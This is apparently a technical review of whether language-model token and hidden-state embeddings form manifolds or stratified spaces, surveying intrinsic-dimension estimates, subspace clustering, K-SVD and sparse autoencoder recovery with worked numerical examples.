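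Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing. If the correction covers the whole vocabulary, the counts of irregular tokens need no further adjustment. If it covers only the tests made at a single token, most of the rejections could be due to chance, and the listed p-values look more like this second case. Of the 68 listed for GPT-2, 57 fall between 0.0001 and 0.001, where chance would put about 45. Even then, dividing a 5% error rate among all the tokens in each vocabulary would leave two irregular tokens in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one each in Mistral and Pythia. The evidence against a manifold therefore holds whichever correction was used, provided the p-values are accurate that far into the tail, but most of the listed irregular tokens may be false positives.

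Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, yet no legible token appears on both of their lists of rejected tokens. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training makes each model's embedding table distinctive, and that prompts may not transfer well from one model to the other. However, two lists made up largely of chance rejections would overlap just as little.

The dimension estimates are stronger evidence that a single dimension cannot describe a whole embedding table. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. In the same table, a 2024 study by Robinson and colleagues found a median dimension of 15.8 for tokens containing a digit and 498 for the rest. The smaller group has 1,694 tokens, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. To show that regions of different dimension meet, the researchers took a slice through a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional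 picture that tries to keep neighbours together, and found that the dimension changed abruptly along it. But t-SNE can join clusters that are separate in the original space, so the plot is weak evidence that the regions meet there.

Llemma's small-radius figure of 4,096 is the dimension of the entire space. With a slope that steep, the count would rise from one token to all 32,016 while the radius grew by only 0.25%. A likelier explanation, given in the 2024 study, is that the nearest hundred or so tokens in its Llemma curves were all at the same distance, possibly because of rounding, which makes the start of a curve almost vertical. Leaving out those neighbours gave a median of 10.5 for tokens without digits, close to the later large-radius median of 11.

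The choice of reach is another weak point. Robinson and colleagues set it by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens, but if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a sharply bent manifold could produce the same changes of slope. They acknowledge this and conclude only that the tables either are not manifolds or are highly curved near some tokens.

A rejection also does not establish that the space is stratified. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, 2025) proves that stratified spaces can produce almost any growth curve. If a curve consists of finitely many straight pieces with whole-number slopes and eventually levels off, some stratified space has a point with exactly that curve. The growth curve at one token therefore cannot count against the stratified hypothesis, and a fit to it is only weak support.

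### Words with several meanings

Ambiguity is one proposed source of irregular points. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, use the example of "mole", which should be close to both "birthmark" and "counterspy", although those two words should be far apart. They imagine a smooth space of meanings in which each sense has its own point. Giving each word only one vector glues the senses of "mole" together, which produces a **pinched manifold**, smooth except at the glued points.

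A word with several senses can lie between them, moderately similar to each, without gluing them together and pinching the manifold. In the plane, for example, the direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have zero similarity to each other.

The experiments used fastText, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word. For each word, Jakubowski and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours, removed the word itself, and kept only the direction from the word to each neighbour. They then scored how far these directions split into separate clumps, as they would around a pinch. For 100 ambiguous words, the score had a correlation of 0.424 with the number of senses that human annotators had identified, but the correlation disappeared when they used only ten neighbours. Across 62,049 words, with the number of senses taken from WordNet, a large dictionary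 database, the correlation was only 0.085. The score accounted for about 18% of the variation in the small sample and under 1% in the large one. They point out that their training text gave poor vectors for most of the extra words, and that WordNet draws finer distinctions than 50 neighbours can reflect. These problems may well explain the drop, but the main evidence still comes from only 100 words. The researchers expect the effect to be weaker in vectors that depend on context.

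Robinson and colleagues also point to ambiguity, because several tokens for which their test rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis are homonyms or can become part of one. "Affect" and "monitor" are both nouns and verbs, and "aunder" completes "launder", which has different meanings for clothes and money. But the same list includes "Malaysian", "laughable" and "Thankfully", and so many English words have more than one use that these examples need a comparison with randomly chosen tokens. Robinson and colleagues also expect ambiguity to show up mainly at large radii. Three of the four fiber bundle rejections in Llemma and Mistral combined are at large radii, but only seven of the nineteen in GPT-2 are.

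The slope test is also poorly suited to finding a pinch. If "mole" joined two regions of the same dimension, it would have about twice as many neighbours at every radius, which would move the whole curve up by $\log 2$ without changing its slope. The slope would instead rise at nearby words, once a ball around one of them extended past the pinch into the other region. A homonym would itself be irregular on this test only if it joined regions of different dimension or density.

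### Whether context removes the irregularities

Robinson and colleagues argue that adding context cannot persistently turn a non-manifold token space into a manifold, even though a word like "river" can clarify the meaning of "bank". They represent a context of $w$ tokens as a point in $T^w$, the set of all sequences of $w$ vectors from the token space $T$. Their Lemma 1 states that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, then so is $Y$. Suppose $T$ is not a manifold but $T^{w-1}$ is. Then $T^w = T^{w-1} \times T$ cannot be a manifold, because the lemma would imply that $T$ is one, so at best every other context length gives a manifold.

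The lemma is false for topological spaces in general. In the 1950s R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space", which is not a manifold, although its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. If $X$ is the line and $Y$ is the dogbone space, both conditions of the lemma hold but its conclusion is false. The published proof treats the projection from $X \times Y$ to $Y$ as a smooth map between manifolds, and so already assumes the conclusion that $Y$ is a manifold.

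The conclusion about context still holds for the shapes relevant here. If $T$ is connected and has pieces of dimension one and two, then $T^w$ has pieces of dimension $w$ and $2w$, so it is not a manifold at any context length. This is stronger than the original claim and needs no lemma. The lemma also holds when $X \times Y$ is a smooth manifold embedded in Euclidean space. A neighbourhood of $X \times Y$ then projects smoothly onto it, and fixing the $X$ coordinate gives a smooth projection onto $Y$, whose image must be a smooth manifold. The lemma fails only in its topological version, and the dogbone counterexample is much more irregular than anything the token tables suggest.

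A larger gap is that $T^w$ contains sequences of vectors straight from the table, before attention has combined them. The later layers might remove the irregularities. Theorem 2 addresses this possibility. Let $T$ lie in a manifold of dimension $d$, let the model's vectors have $\ell$ numbers, and let someone collect $m$ output tokens from a model with a context window of $w$ tokens. If

$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \quad\text{and}\quad w \ge m,$$

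then a generic transformer embeds $T^w$ in its output, which means that the output contains a continuous, undistorted-in-topology copy of the input space, irregular points included. Both conditions can hold only if $2d < \ell$. For GPT-2, with $w = 1{,}024$ and $\ell = 768$, the large-radius median of 14 requires 38 output tokens. The small-radius median of 389 would require 1,038, more than the window allows. Mistral and Pythia meet the conditions with either median, and Llemma only with the large-radius one.

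Using a median here is questionable because the manifold in the theorem has to contain every token, including the half whose local dimension is above the median. Even the highest local dimension may not be enough. For example, two crossing lines have local dimension one everywhere except at the crossing, but the smallest manifold that contains both is two-dimensional. The theorem is also "generic", which means that it holds for almost all transformers, but training could in principle produce one of the exceptions.

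Robinson and colleagues predict from these results that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. The theorem does not imply this, because an embedding is continuous and so sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs even at an irregular point. Robinson and colleagues did not measure the stability of answers and leave that experiment to future work. A simple version would take pairs of prompts with the same meaning, only one of which contains a listed token, and compare how much the answers vary.

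### A room with a corridor

Nobody knows the true shape of a token table, so simulations are the best check on these methods. Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, sampled points from a two-dimensional room with a winding one-dimensional corridor attached and compared several standard estimators of local dimension. Even with uniform sampling, some estimators overestimated the dimension in certain regions and others underestimated it. The neighbour count correctly showed the drop from two dimensions to one, but it was too low at the corridor's sharpest bends. Curry and Speranzon advise trusting the variation in such estimates more than their absolute values.

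Growth curves at individual points were more informative. The slope was 2 at the centre of the room. At a point in the corridor, it began at 1 and rose at a radius of about 0.3, where the ball started to include part of the room. The test rejects a fiber bundle because of this increase. At the junction, the only place where the dimension changes, the slope was close to 2, so the method did not detect the change.

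For example, suppose the room has 1,000 points per unit of area, the corridor has 100 per unit of length, and the corridor opens from the middle of a straight wall. A ball of radius 0.5 centred on the junction contains about 393 points from a half-disc of the room and 50 from the corridor. At radius 1 the figures are 1,571 and 100. The slope is 1.9 because most of the points come from the room. The test may therefore pass a token at the irregularity and flag one some distance away.

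HADES, the singularity test from the previous section, located the junction accurately. However, the computation it requires grows too fast for large, high-dimensional datasets, whereas the neighbour count requires little more than a table of distances.

### The same test on game-playing agents

Curry and colleagues applied the neighbour count to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by receiving rewards. They trained a small transformer to collect two coins in a dark room while avoiding spotlights. Each "token" was a screenshot, so its vector came from an image-processing network rather than a lookup table. About 4,500 screenshots fell into four groups, with estimated dimensions of 6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21. Scenes crowded with spotlights tended to have higher estimates.

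In four of the eight growth curves that Curry and colleagues plotted, the slope fell and then rose again, which is inconsistent with a fiber bundle. They judged this by eye and reported no significance test. Their dimension estimates depended on the fitting window. A fixed range of radii gave values of up to 45, whereas fitting between the 50th and 90th neighbours gave almost none above 21. In two example games, the estimated dimension rose around when the agent collected a coin. They suggest that it rises when the agent has several good options, but this is a conjecture because it rests on two games and an explanation chosen afterwards.

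Curry and Speranzon found a more specific structure in another game, where the agent had to reach a square during a set period. Their 250 runs produced 48,500 vectors, about 7,600 of them distinct. A UMAP plot showed two lobes joined at a narrow neck. HADES, run on a compressed version of the original vectors, marked points at the neck as non-manifold. This is better evidence than the plot alone, because UMAP imposes a smooth structure. The lobes are less surprising, since one holds screenshots with a filled square and the other screenshots with an empty one. In a second, harder game HADES ran out of memory, and they call their claim there weaker.

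### Hidden states

Research on hidden states usually asks how many dimensions they have at each layer, using distances to a few nearest neighbours. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a common estimator to hidden states that a model produces while solving school mathematics problems. For each hidden state, it compares the distance to the 20th nearest neighbour with the distances to the nearer ones:

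$$m = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{1}{\bar{m}}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, $k$ is 20, and $\bar{m}$ is the mean of $m$ over all the hidden states. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the nearest neighbours are at almost equal distances. With one hidden state and $k = 3$, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 0.96, while neighbours at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 give 7.4.

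A popular variant, TwoNN, uses only the ratio between each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, half of these ratios exceed $2^{1/d}$. This threshold is 2 on a line and 1.035 in twenty dimensions, so high estimates depend on small differences in distance.

The estimated dimensions are much lower than the width of the vectors. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN estimates for each layer of six models from three families, with vectors of 768 to 2,048 numbers. The dimension rose in the early layers, peaked at about 19 to 22 in every model (1–3% of the width), and fell towards the final layer. A maximum-likelihood estimator gave similar results except at layer 0, before the first round of attention, where its values were much higher. The study attributes this to the nearly uniform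 spread of the raw embedding vectors. Because layer-0 vectors are the closest to the token table, this discrepancy is another reason not to assume that a dimension measured in later layers also applies to the table.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and models whose vectors have more than 3,500 coordinates. TwoNN estimates of the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden state peaked in the middle layers of every model. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen in some cases had another peak near the last layer. This reproduced findings by Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and Cheng and colleagues (2025).

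The estimated dimension depends somewhat on the type of text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found dimensions of 5 to 38 in models with widths of 768 to 4,096, on both template-based questions and real datasets. For GPT-2 Large, the last-layer estimates ranged from 15.9 to 21.9 across nine datasets. These GPT-2 Large estimates are for the feed-forward output, which is added to the hidden state, rather than for the hidden state itself.

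The dimension of a sample can also depend on which token positions it includes, even at the same layer of the same model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that researchers often measure only the last position because it can draw on the entire text. This gives one point per text, whereas sampling every position gives many points per text, and those points may be one another's nearest neighbours.

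None of these measurements tests whether the embeddings lie on a manifold. When 10,000 points are spread evenly through a twenty-dimensional cube, the typical spacing between them is about 0.63 of the cube's side. Neighbours this far apart don't show local structure, so a dimension estimate of 20 describes the shape at a coarse scale.

Curry and colleagues also object that averaging over all points assumes the points lie on one manifold. If half the hidden states lay on a piece of dimension 5 and half on a separate piece of dimension 35, the formula above would give 8.75, which is the dimension of neither piece. A peak of 20 in the middle layers could therefore come from one 20-dimensional manifold or from many pieces of different dimensions. Distinguishing these cases requires estimating the dimension of separate regions. Li and Sarwate do this for whole-text vectors and get different dimensions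 for the five strata they propose.

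## When can a sparse dictionary recover the subspaces that data came from?

Estimating each region's dimension separately requires knowing which vectors belong to it. When the regions are flat, grouping the vectors this way is the subspace clustering problem. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) defines the problem as finding, from the points alone, the number of subspaces, their dimensions, a basis for each, and the assignment of points to subspaces. It is easy to find the subspaces with PCA once the points are grouped, or to group the points by nearest subspace once the subspaces are known.

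Several algorithms provably recover the subspaces when there are enough well-spread points, the angles between subspaces are large enough, and the noise is low. The best-known guarantee often cannot apply to dictionaries as large as those researchers fit to language models, so recovery in those cases is unproven, though it may still be possible.

### K-subspaces: assign, refit, repeat

K-subspaces starts from a guess at the assignment. It fits a subspace to each group by PCA, moves every point to its nearest subspace, and repeats until no point moves. No step can increase the total squared distance

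$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert z_i-U_kU_k^\top z_i\rVert^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the $k$-th group and the columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace. The vector $U_kU_k^\top z_i$ is the point of that subspace closest to $z_i$.

Suppose three points lie on a vertical line, at (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3), and four lie in the horizontal plane z = 0, at (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). The algorithm has to fit one line and one plane, and it starts with (2, 0, 0) wrongly assigned to the line's group and (0, 0, 1) wrongly assigned to the plane's group.

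1. In the line's group, the squared coordinates sum to 4 along $x$, 0 along $y$ and 13 along $z$, so PCA fits the vertical axis.
2. In the plane's group the sums are 8, 6 and 1, so PCA fits the floor.
3. Both misplaced points now move to the correct group, and the error falls to zero.

The algorithm gives a wrong answer from a worse start, with (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) in the line's group and the other four points in the plane's. PCA then fits the $x$ axis and the plane through the $y$ and $z$ axes. The point (2, 1, 0) is 1 away from the axis and 2 away from the plane, so it stays in the line's group, and every other point also keeps its group. The algorithm stops with a squared error of 2 and the true line inside the wrong plane.

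Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, prove that if the method starts close enough to the correct assignment of points to subspaces, it reaches that assignment with high probability. The number of rounds grows only as $\log\log N$ for $N$ points. To find such a start, they link points with large inner products and cluster the resulting graph. Their proof assumes noise-free points spread uniformly over the directions of each subspace.

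K-subspaces normally needs the dimensions in advance. Wang and colleagues instead set each group's dimension where its PCA variances drop most sharply. For the four floor points, the unscaled variances are 12, 6 and 0, so the two drops are equal. If the points were stretched slightly along $x$, this rule would give the floor dimension 1, like a line, which is one reason an even spread matters.

### Sparse subspace clustering: points built from other points

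Sparse subspace clustering (SSC), Elhamifar and Vidal's method, needs neither a starting guess nor the dimensions. It uses the data as its own dictionary. If the columns of $Y$ are the data points, SSC solves

$$\min_{c_i}\lVert c_i\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i=Yc_i,\quad c_{ii}=0$$

for each point $y_i$. The quantity $\lVert c_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and minimising it favours codes with few non-zero entries. The condition $c_{ii}=0$ stops a point from being its own code. A point on a plane needs only two others from that plane, so a sparse code should pick neighbours from the right subspace, even if they are far away. SSC then links points $i$ and $j$ with strength $|c_{ij}|+|c_{ji}|$ and splits the graph into groups with weak links between them.

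In the seven-point example, the code for (2, 1, 0) with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is (2, 0, 0) plus half of (0, 2, 0), which has a sum of 1.5. The code for (0, 0, 1) is a third of (0, 0, 3). Linking every point to the points in its code gives a graph with two separate pieces, one containing the line's three points and the other the floor's four. PCA on each piece then gives dimension one for the line and two for the floor.

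SSC could not fail here because the line and the floor are **independent**, meaning their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that if the data are exact and each subspace's points span it, SSC never links points from different independent subspaces. However, a 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 409 independent ten-dimensional subspaces.

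A second theorem covers subspaces that are only disjoint, meaning that every pair meets only at the origin. For points of length 1, it is enough that

$$\max_{\tilde Y_i}\sigma_{d_i}(\tilde Y_i)>\sqrt{d_i}\,\max_{j\neq i}\cos\theta_{ij}$$

for every subspace $i$. Here $d_i$ is its dimension and $\theta_{ij}$ is the smallest angle between a vector in it and a vector in subspace $j$. The left-hand side measures the spread of the best set of $d_i$ points from subspace $i$. It is 1 if they are at right angles and close to 0 if they almost fit in a smaller subspace. Even with ideal spread, planes must be more than 45° apart, and ten-dimensional subspaces about 72°.

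In simulations with four-dimensional subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal found large errors when either the angle between the subspaces or the number of points was small, and no errors when both were large enough. At small angles, extra points made the clustering worse because they added wrong links.

SSC can work well on real data even when the angle condition fails. In videos of moving objects, the tracked points on each object lie close to a subspace of dimension at most four, for which the condition would require an angle of more than 60°. The smallest angle between subspaces was below 10° in all 155 of Elhamifar and Vidal's videos, yet SSC misassigned only 2.18% of the points on average. Some of these subspaces may have been independent, in which case the angle would not matter if the points lay exactly in them.

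SSC can also split oddly distributed points from a single subspace of dimension four or more into several pieces, even if there are no wrong links. It may also have trouble with affine subspaces. For example, the lines $x=-1$ and $x=1$ are separate, but the smallest linear subspace containing either one is the whole plane. Elhamifar and Vidal handle this by requiring each point's coefficients to sum to 1. Scale is harder to fix, since a million hidden states would need a table of $10^{12}$ coefficients, most of them zero. The computation in a round of K-subspaces grows only in proportion to the number of points.

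### How much overlap and noise is tolerable

The smallest angle is a crude measure of overlap. A floor and a wall meet along a line, so their smallest angle is zero, although most of their points are easy to tell apart. A finer measure uses all the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between the subspaces, and each later one is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already used. For two subspaces of dimension $d$, the normalised **affinity** is

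$$\sqrt{\frac{\cos^2\theta_1+\dots+\cos^2\theta_d}{d}},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The floor and the wall have angles of 0° and 90°, so their affinity is 0.71.

*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (2011) shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, clustering is possible until the affinity between subspaces gets close to 1. According to Wang and colleagues, the affinity allowed by most earlier guarantees shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log N}$ as the number of points $N$ grows, while their result for K-subspaces allows a constant affinity.

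When the data are noisy, subspaces must overlap less to be recovered. Heckel and Bölcskei (2013), in *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding*, link each point to the points at the smallest angles from it. They prove an explicit trade-off in which the method tolerates less noise as the subspaces get closer. Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès (2013), in *Robust subspace clustering*, prove that an algorithm inspired by SSC can recover subspaces accurately from noisy data.

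Noise in high dimensions does less harm than its total length suggests. An error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a total length of 0.64, which is large next to a point of length 1. Only about 0.03 of that length falls within any given ten-dimensional subspace, so PCA on many points can still find the subspace. As noise grows, it first hides the directions in which a subspace's points vary least. *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2013) notes that in both motion and face data, the variation within each subspace falls off quickly from one direction to the next.

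These results concern a few subspaces with many points in each. A sparse dictionary with 64 active atoms per point generates a vast number of subspaces, and two that share 63 atoms have an affinity of at least 0.99. Most of the subspaces would contain no data points, so clustering cannot work and recovery has to mean finding the atoms.

### K-SVD: learning the atoms

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced an alternating algorithm of the same name. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as generalising k-means, a standard clustering method, by letting a vector belong to several clusters at once.

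The coding step must find the best $k$ atoms for each vector. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Matching pursuit is a quick approximation that picks the atom with the largest inner product with the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. With the earlier atoms $d_1$ to $d_4$ and the vector (2, 2, 2), it first picks $d_4$ with coefficient 3.33 and then $d_3$ with 0.89. These are the right atoms, but the exact coefficients are 3 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this error by refitting all the chosen coefficients after each pick.

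K-SVD updates one atom at a time. It takes the vectors that use the atom and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms. If the atom and the codes were right, the remainders would all lie along one line. K-SVD uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits the remainders, replaces the atom with that direction, and updates the atom's coefficients at the same time.

K-SVD returns atoms and sparse codes, and the subspaces have to be inferred from which atoms the codes use together. A dictionary for the line and the floor needs one vertical atom and two floor atoms, which can point in any two floor directions that are not parallel. The floor is the span of the two atoms that occur together in the codes, while the vertical atom occurs alone. Li and Sarwate use a mixture of dictionaries, which learns this kind of grouping by fitting a separate dictionary to each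 region.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even with the correct dictionary, a vector may have more than one sparse code. The **coherence** $\mu$ of a dictionary of unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. If

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1},$$

no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms.

To see why, take the difference $h$ between two such codes for the same vector, which, as before, has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and rebuilds zero. Let $h_j$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Because $h_jd_j$ has to cancel the other terms, taking inner products with $d_j$ gives

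$$|h_j|\le\mu\sum_{i\neq j}|h_i|\le\mu(2k-1)|h_j|,$$

which is impossible if $\mu$ is below $1/(2k-1)$, unless $h$ is zero. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, use the equivalent form $k<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. Under this condition, both orthogonal matching pursuit and minimising the sum of absolute coefficients will find the code.

The small dictionary has coherence $\tfrac23$, the inner product of $d_1$ and $d_4$, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active atom. This fits the earlier finding that (1, 1, 0) has two codes with two atoms each. But (2, 2, 2) has only one two-atom code, so a vector's code can be unique even when the guarantee does not apply.

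Large dictionaries cannot have arbitrarily low coherence, because there is not enough room to keep all the atoms apart. The Welch bound states that $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions must satisfy

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

No dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions can meet the guarantee's condition when 64 atoms are active at a time. The guarantee needs coherence below $1/127$, or about 0.0079, but by the Welch bound, any dictionary of this size has coherence of at least about 0.0146. Even a dictionary that reached the Welch bound would have a guarantee for at most 34 active atoms.

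The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this does not show that recovery fails. Codes with 64 active atoms are unique whenever every set of 128 atoms is linearly independent. If the 32,768 atoms were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, every set of up to 4,096 would be independent with probability one, so codes with up to 2,048 active atoms would be unique, far more than 34. Finding the code efficiently and in the presence of noise is harder, but guarantees based on coherence are too conservative there as well, because coherence depends only on the two atoms closest to parallel. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" and mention a finer alternative, the restricted isometry property, which measures how well a dictionary preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

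Learning the dictionary as well as the codes takes many samples. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples that grows as the square of the number of atoms, for Gaussian coefficients and noise. They also show that the number of active atoms for which recovery is guaranteed grows as the square root of the embedding dimension. The Stanford AI Lab's summary mistakenly gives the number of recoverable atoms as growing with the square of the number of samples, and the number of recoverable concepts per sample with the square of the dimension, when both should grow as square roots.

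### K-SVD on hidden states

Valentin and colleagues developed the version of K-SVD that runs in eight minutes. It computes the inner products between atoms once instead of at every step, updates many atoms in parallel, and uses a fresh batch of 65,536 vectors in each round. They estimate that a basic implementation would take more than 30 days.

They trained it on 2.6 million hidden states from layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, each a vector of 2,304 numbers. The dictionaries had 4,096 or 16,384 atoms, with 20, 40 or 80 active. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the smaller dictionaries beat standard ReLU SAEs on nearly every comparison and were generally competitive with newer SAEs. The exception in both cases was autointerpretability, which measures how well a short description captures what an atom responds to. Results on Pythia-160M were similar.

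The smaller dictionaries were also highly coherent. Many atoms had an almost exact duplicate, with an inner product close to 1, so the uniqueness guarantee covers only one active atom. Valentin and colleagues then trained the atoms in groups, fitting each group to what the previous groups had left unexplained. This "Matryoshka" structure reduced the coherence and improved autointerpretability. They suggest that the two changes are connected, but the larger dictionaries fit this explanation poorly. Those dictionaries had fairly low coherence without the Matryoshka structure, and adding it did not significantly improve their autointerpretability.

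Reconstruction error levelled off after about 1.3 million hidden states for both dictionary sizes, even though the lower bound on the number of samples needed to find the true atoms is sixteen times higher for the larger dictionary. The bound does not apply to reconstruction error, so a flat error curve does not show that the sample was large enough to find the true atoms. SAEBench cannot show this either, because nobody knows Gemma's true atoms.

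### Low error without recovery

A dictionary can rebuild every vector perfectly and still miss the subspaces. For the line and the floor, a dictionary could have the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, with two allowed per vector. The first two atoms rebuild the floor, and the first and third rebuild the line. For example, (0, 0, 3) equals $3\sqrt2$ times the third atom minus 3 times the first. The error is zero, but no atom lies on the line. This can happen because the line needs only one atom and each vector may use two. Any method that uses the same number of atoms for every vector has this problem.

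*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves more general results for SAEs and related networks. It assumes that hidden states are sparse sums of single directions, and approximates the error by treating each feature as if it occurred alone. When an SAE has more units than there are features, many solutions have zero approximate error, and some of them match none of the true directions. Some SAEs add a sparsity penalty that would exclude some of these solutions, but the analysis leaves it out.

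Training can also stop before it reaches zero error. In their simplest example, the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has two units but can use only one at a time. Suppose the first unit responds equally to both features and has the atom $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the second never responds. Each feature then has a squared error of $\tfrac12$. Adjusting the first unit cannot reduce the total error, and the second stays off under any small change because the first always responds more strongly. The SAE is stuck at a total error of 1, although giving each feature its own unit would reduce the error to zero.

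Tang and colleagues call such points **spurious partial minima**. At a partial minimum, changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss. They prove that a spurious one exists for every achievable assignment of features to units in which at least one unit responds to several features. Changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss, so the theorem does not show how often training gets stuck. They also found that restarting inactive units lowered the final error of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that ordinary training had stopped at a poor solution.

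Measuring recovery requires data with known features. Tang and colleagues generated vectors from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each absent about 99% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 units. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's input weights had a similarity above 0.95 to its direction. TopK SAEs recovered 84.9% of the features, and ReLU SAEs recovered none. Fixing some units to known features in advance raised TopK recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%. The score may understate recovery by the ReLU SAEs, because it uses the input weights, which detect a feature, rather than the atoms that rebuild it, and the two can differ in an SAE.

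On real data, a dictionary that reconstructs better can separate concepts worse. Valentin and colleagues also compared K-SVD with a TopK SAE on whole-image vectors from the vision model DINOv2-S. With 16 active atoms, K-SVD explained 80.1% of the variance and the SAE 74.9%. But a classifier that had to recognise each kind of image from a single atom was 83.3% accurate with K-SVD and 90.7% accurate with the SAE.

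## Does a separate dictionary for each region reveal strata in LLM embeddings?

Li and Sarwate looked for strata in text vectors by training seven sparse dictionaries together with a small network that sets how much each dictionary contributes to a given text. They conclude that the vectors form a collection of pieces with different dimensions rather than one smooth surface, but their evidence is too weak to support this. The groups of texts they found differ in how their vectors spread out, but arbitrary pieces of a single smooth surface can differ in the same way, and the study includes no comparison that would distinguish the two cases. They also cite earlier work on token tables in support, but those tables contain a different set of points from the text vectors they studied.

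### One text vector from start to finish

The method is a **mixture of experts**, a model in which several sub-models process the same input and a gate sets how much each contributes to the output. Each expert here is a sparse dictionary with its own limit on the number of active atoms. The following example uses two small experts in three dimensions and the text vector $z = (2, 1, 0)$.

The gate multiplies $z$ by a learned matrix $W_q$ to get a shorter vector $q$, called the query. Every expert $e$ has a learned key $k_e$ of the same length as the query. The inner product of query and key gives the expert's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

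$$q = W_q z,\qquad \sigma_e=\frac{q\cdot k_e}{\sqrt{Q}},\qquad w_e=\frac{\exp(\sigma_e)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j)},$$

where $Q$ is the number of entries in the query. If the query is simply the first coordinate of $z$, then $Q = 1$ and $q = 2$. Keys of 0.5 and 1 give scores of 1 and 2, and weights of 0.27 and 0.73.

Each expert then computes a code for $z$ over its own atoms, keeps the $s$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Suppose both experts have atoms along the three axes, but one may keep a single coefficient and the other may keep two. Both start from the code (2, 1, 0). The stricter expert rebuilds (2, 0, 0) and the other rebuilds (2, 1, 0). The gate's weights blend the two:

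$$\hat z=\sum_e w_e D_e\gamma_e = 0.27\,(2,0,0)+0.73\,(2,1,0)=(2,\;0.73,\;0).$$

Li and Sarwate call $s$ the sparsity level. It counts active atoms, so a higher level means a less sparse code. The weighted level for this text is $0.27 \times 1 + 0.73 \times 2 = 1.73$, and they report averages of the same quantity for each stratum. (Their formula for $D\gamma$ has mismatched sizes, with as many coefficients as the text vector has numbers. They presumably meant one coefficient per atom.)

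### Computing the code with LISTA

The code itself comes from **LISTA**, a learned version of an older algorithm called ISTA. ISTA starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats the update

$$\gamma \leftarrow h_\theta\!\left(W_e z + S\gamma\right),\qquad W_e=\tfrac1c D^\top,\qquad S=I-\tfrac1c D^\top D.$$

Here $c$ is a constant larger than any eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, and $h_\theta$ moves each coefficient towards zero by $\theta$, stopping at zero. The term $W_e z$ measures how well each atom matches the input, and $S$ makes overlapping atoms suppress one another.

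For example, take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the input (1, 0). The input equals the first atom, but its inner product with the second is 0.8, so an encoder that used only inner products would activate both. With $c = 2$ and $\theta = 0.05$, ISTA's first step also activates both, with coefficients 0.45 and 0.35. The second coefficient then shrinks at every step and reaches zero at step 21. The code converges to (0.9, 0), slightly short of (1, 0) because of the shrinkage. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) calls this competition between atoms "explaining away".

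LISTA keeps the form of the update but fixes the number of steps in advance and learns $W_e$, $S$ and $\theta$ from examples. According to *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018), LISTA usually has 10 to 20 steps, and ISTA needs ten to a hundred times as many for the same accuracy. This speedup holds only for inputs like those in the training data.

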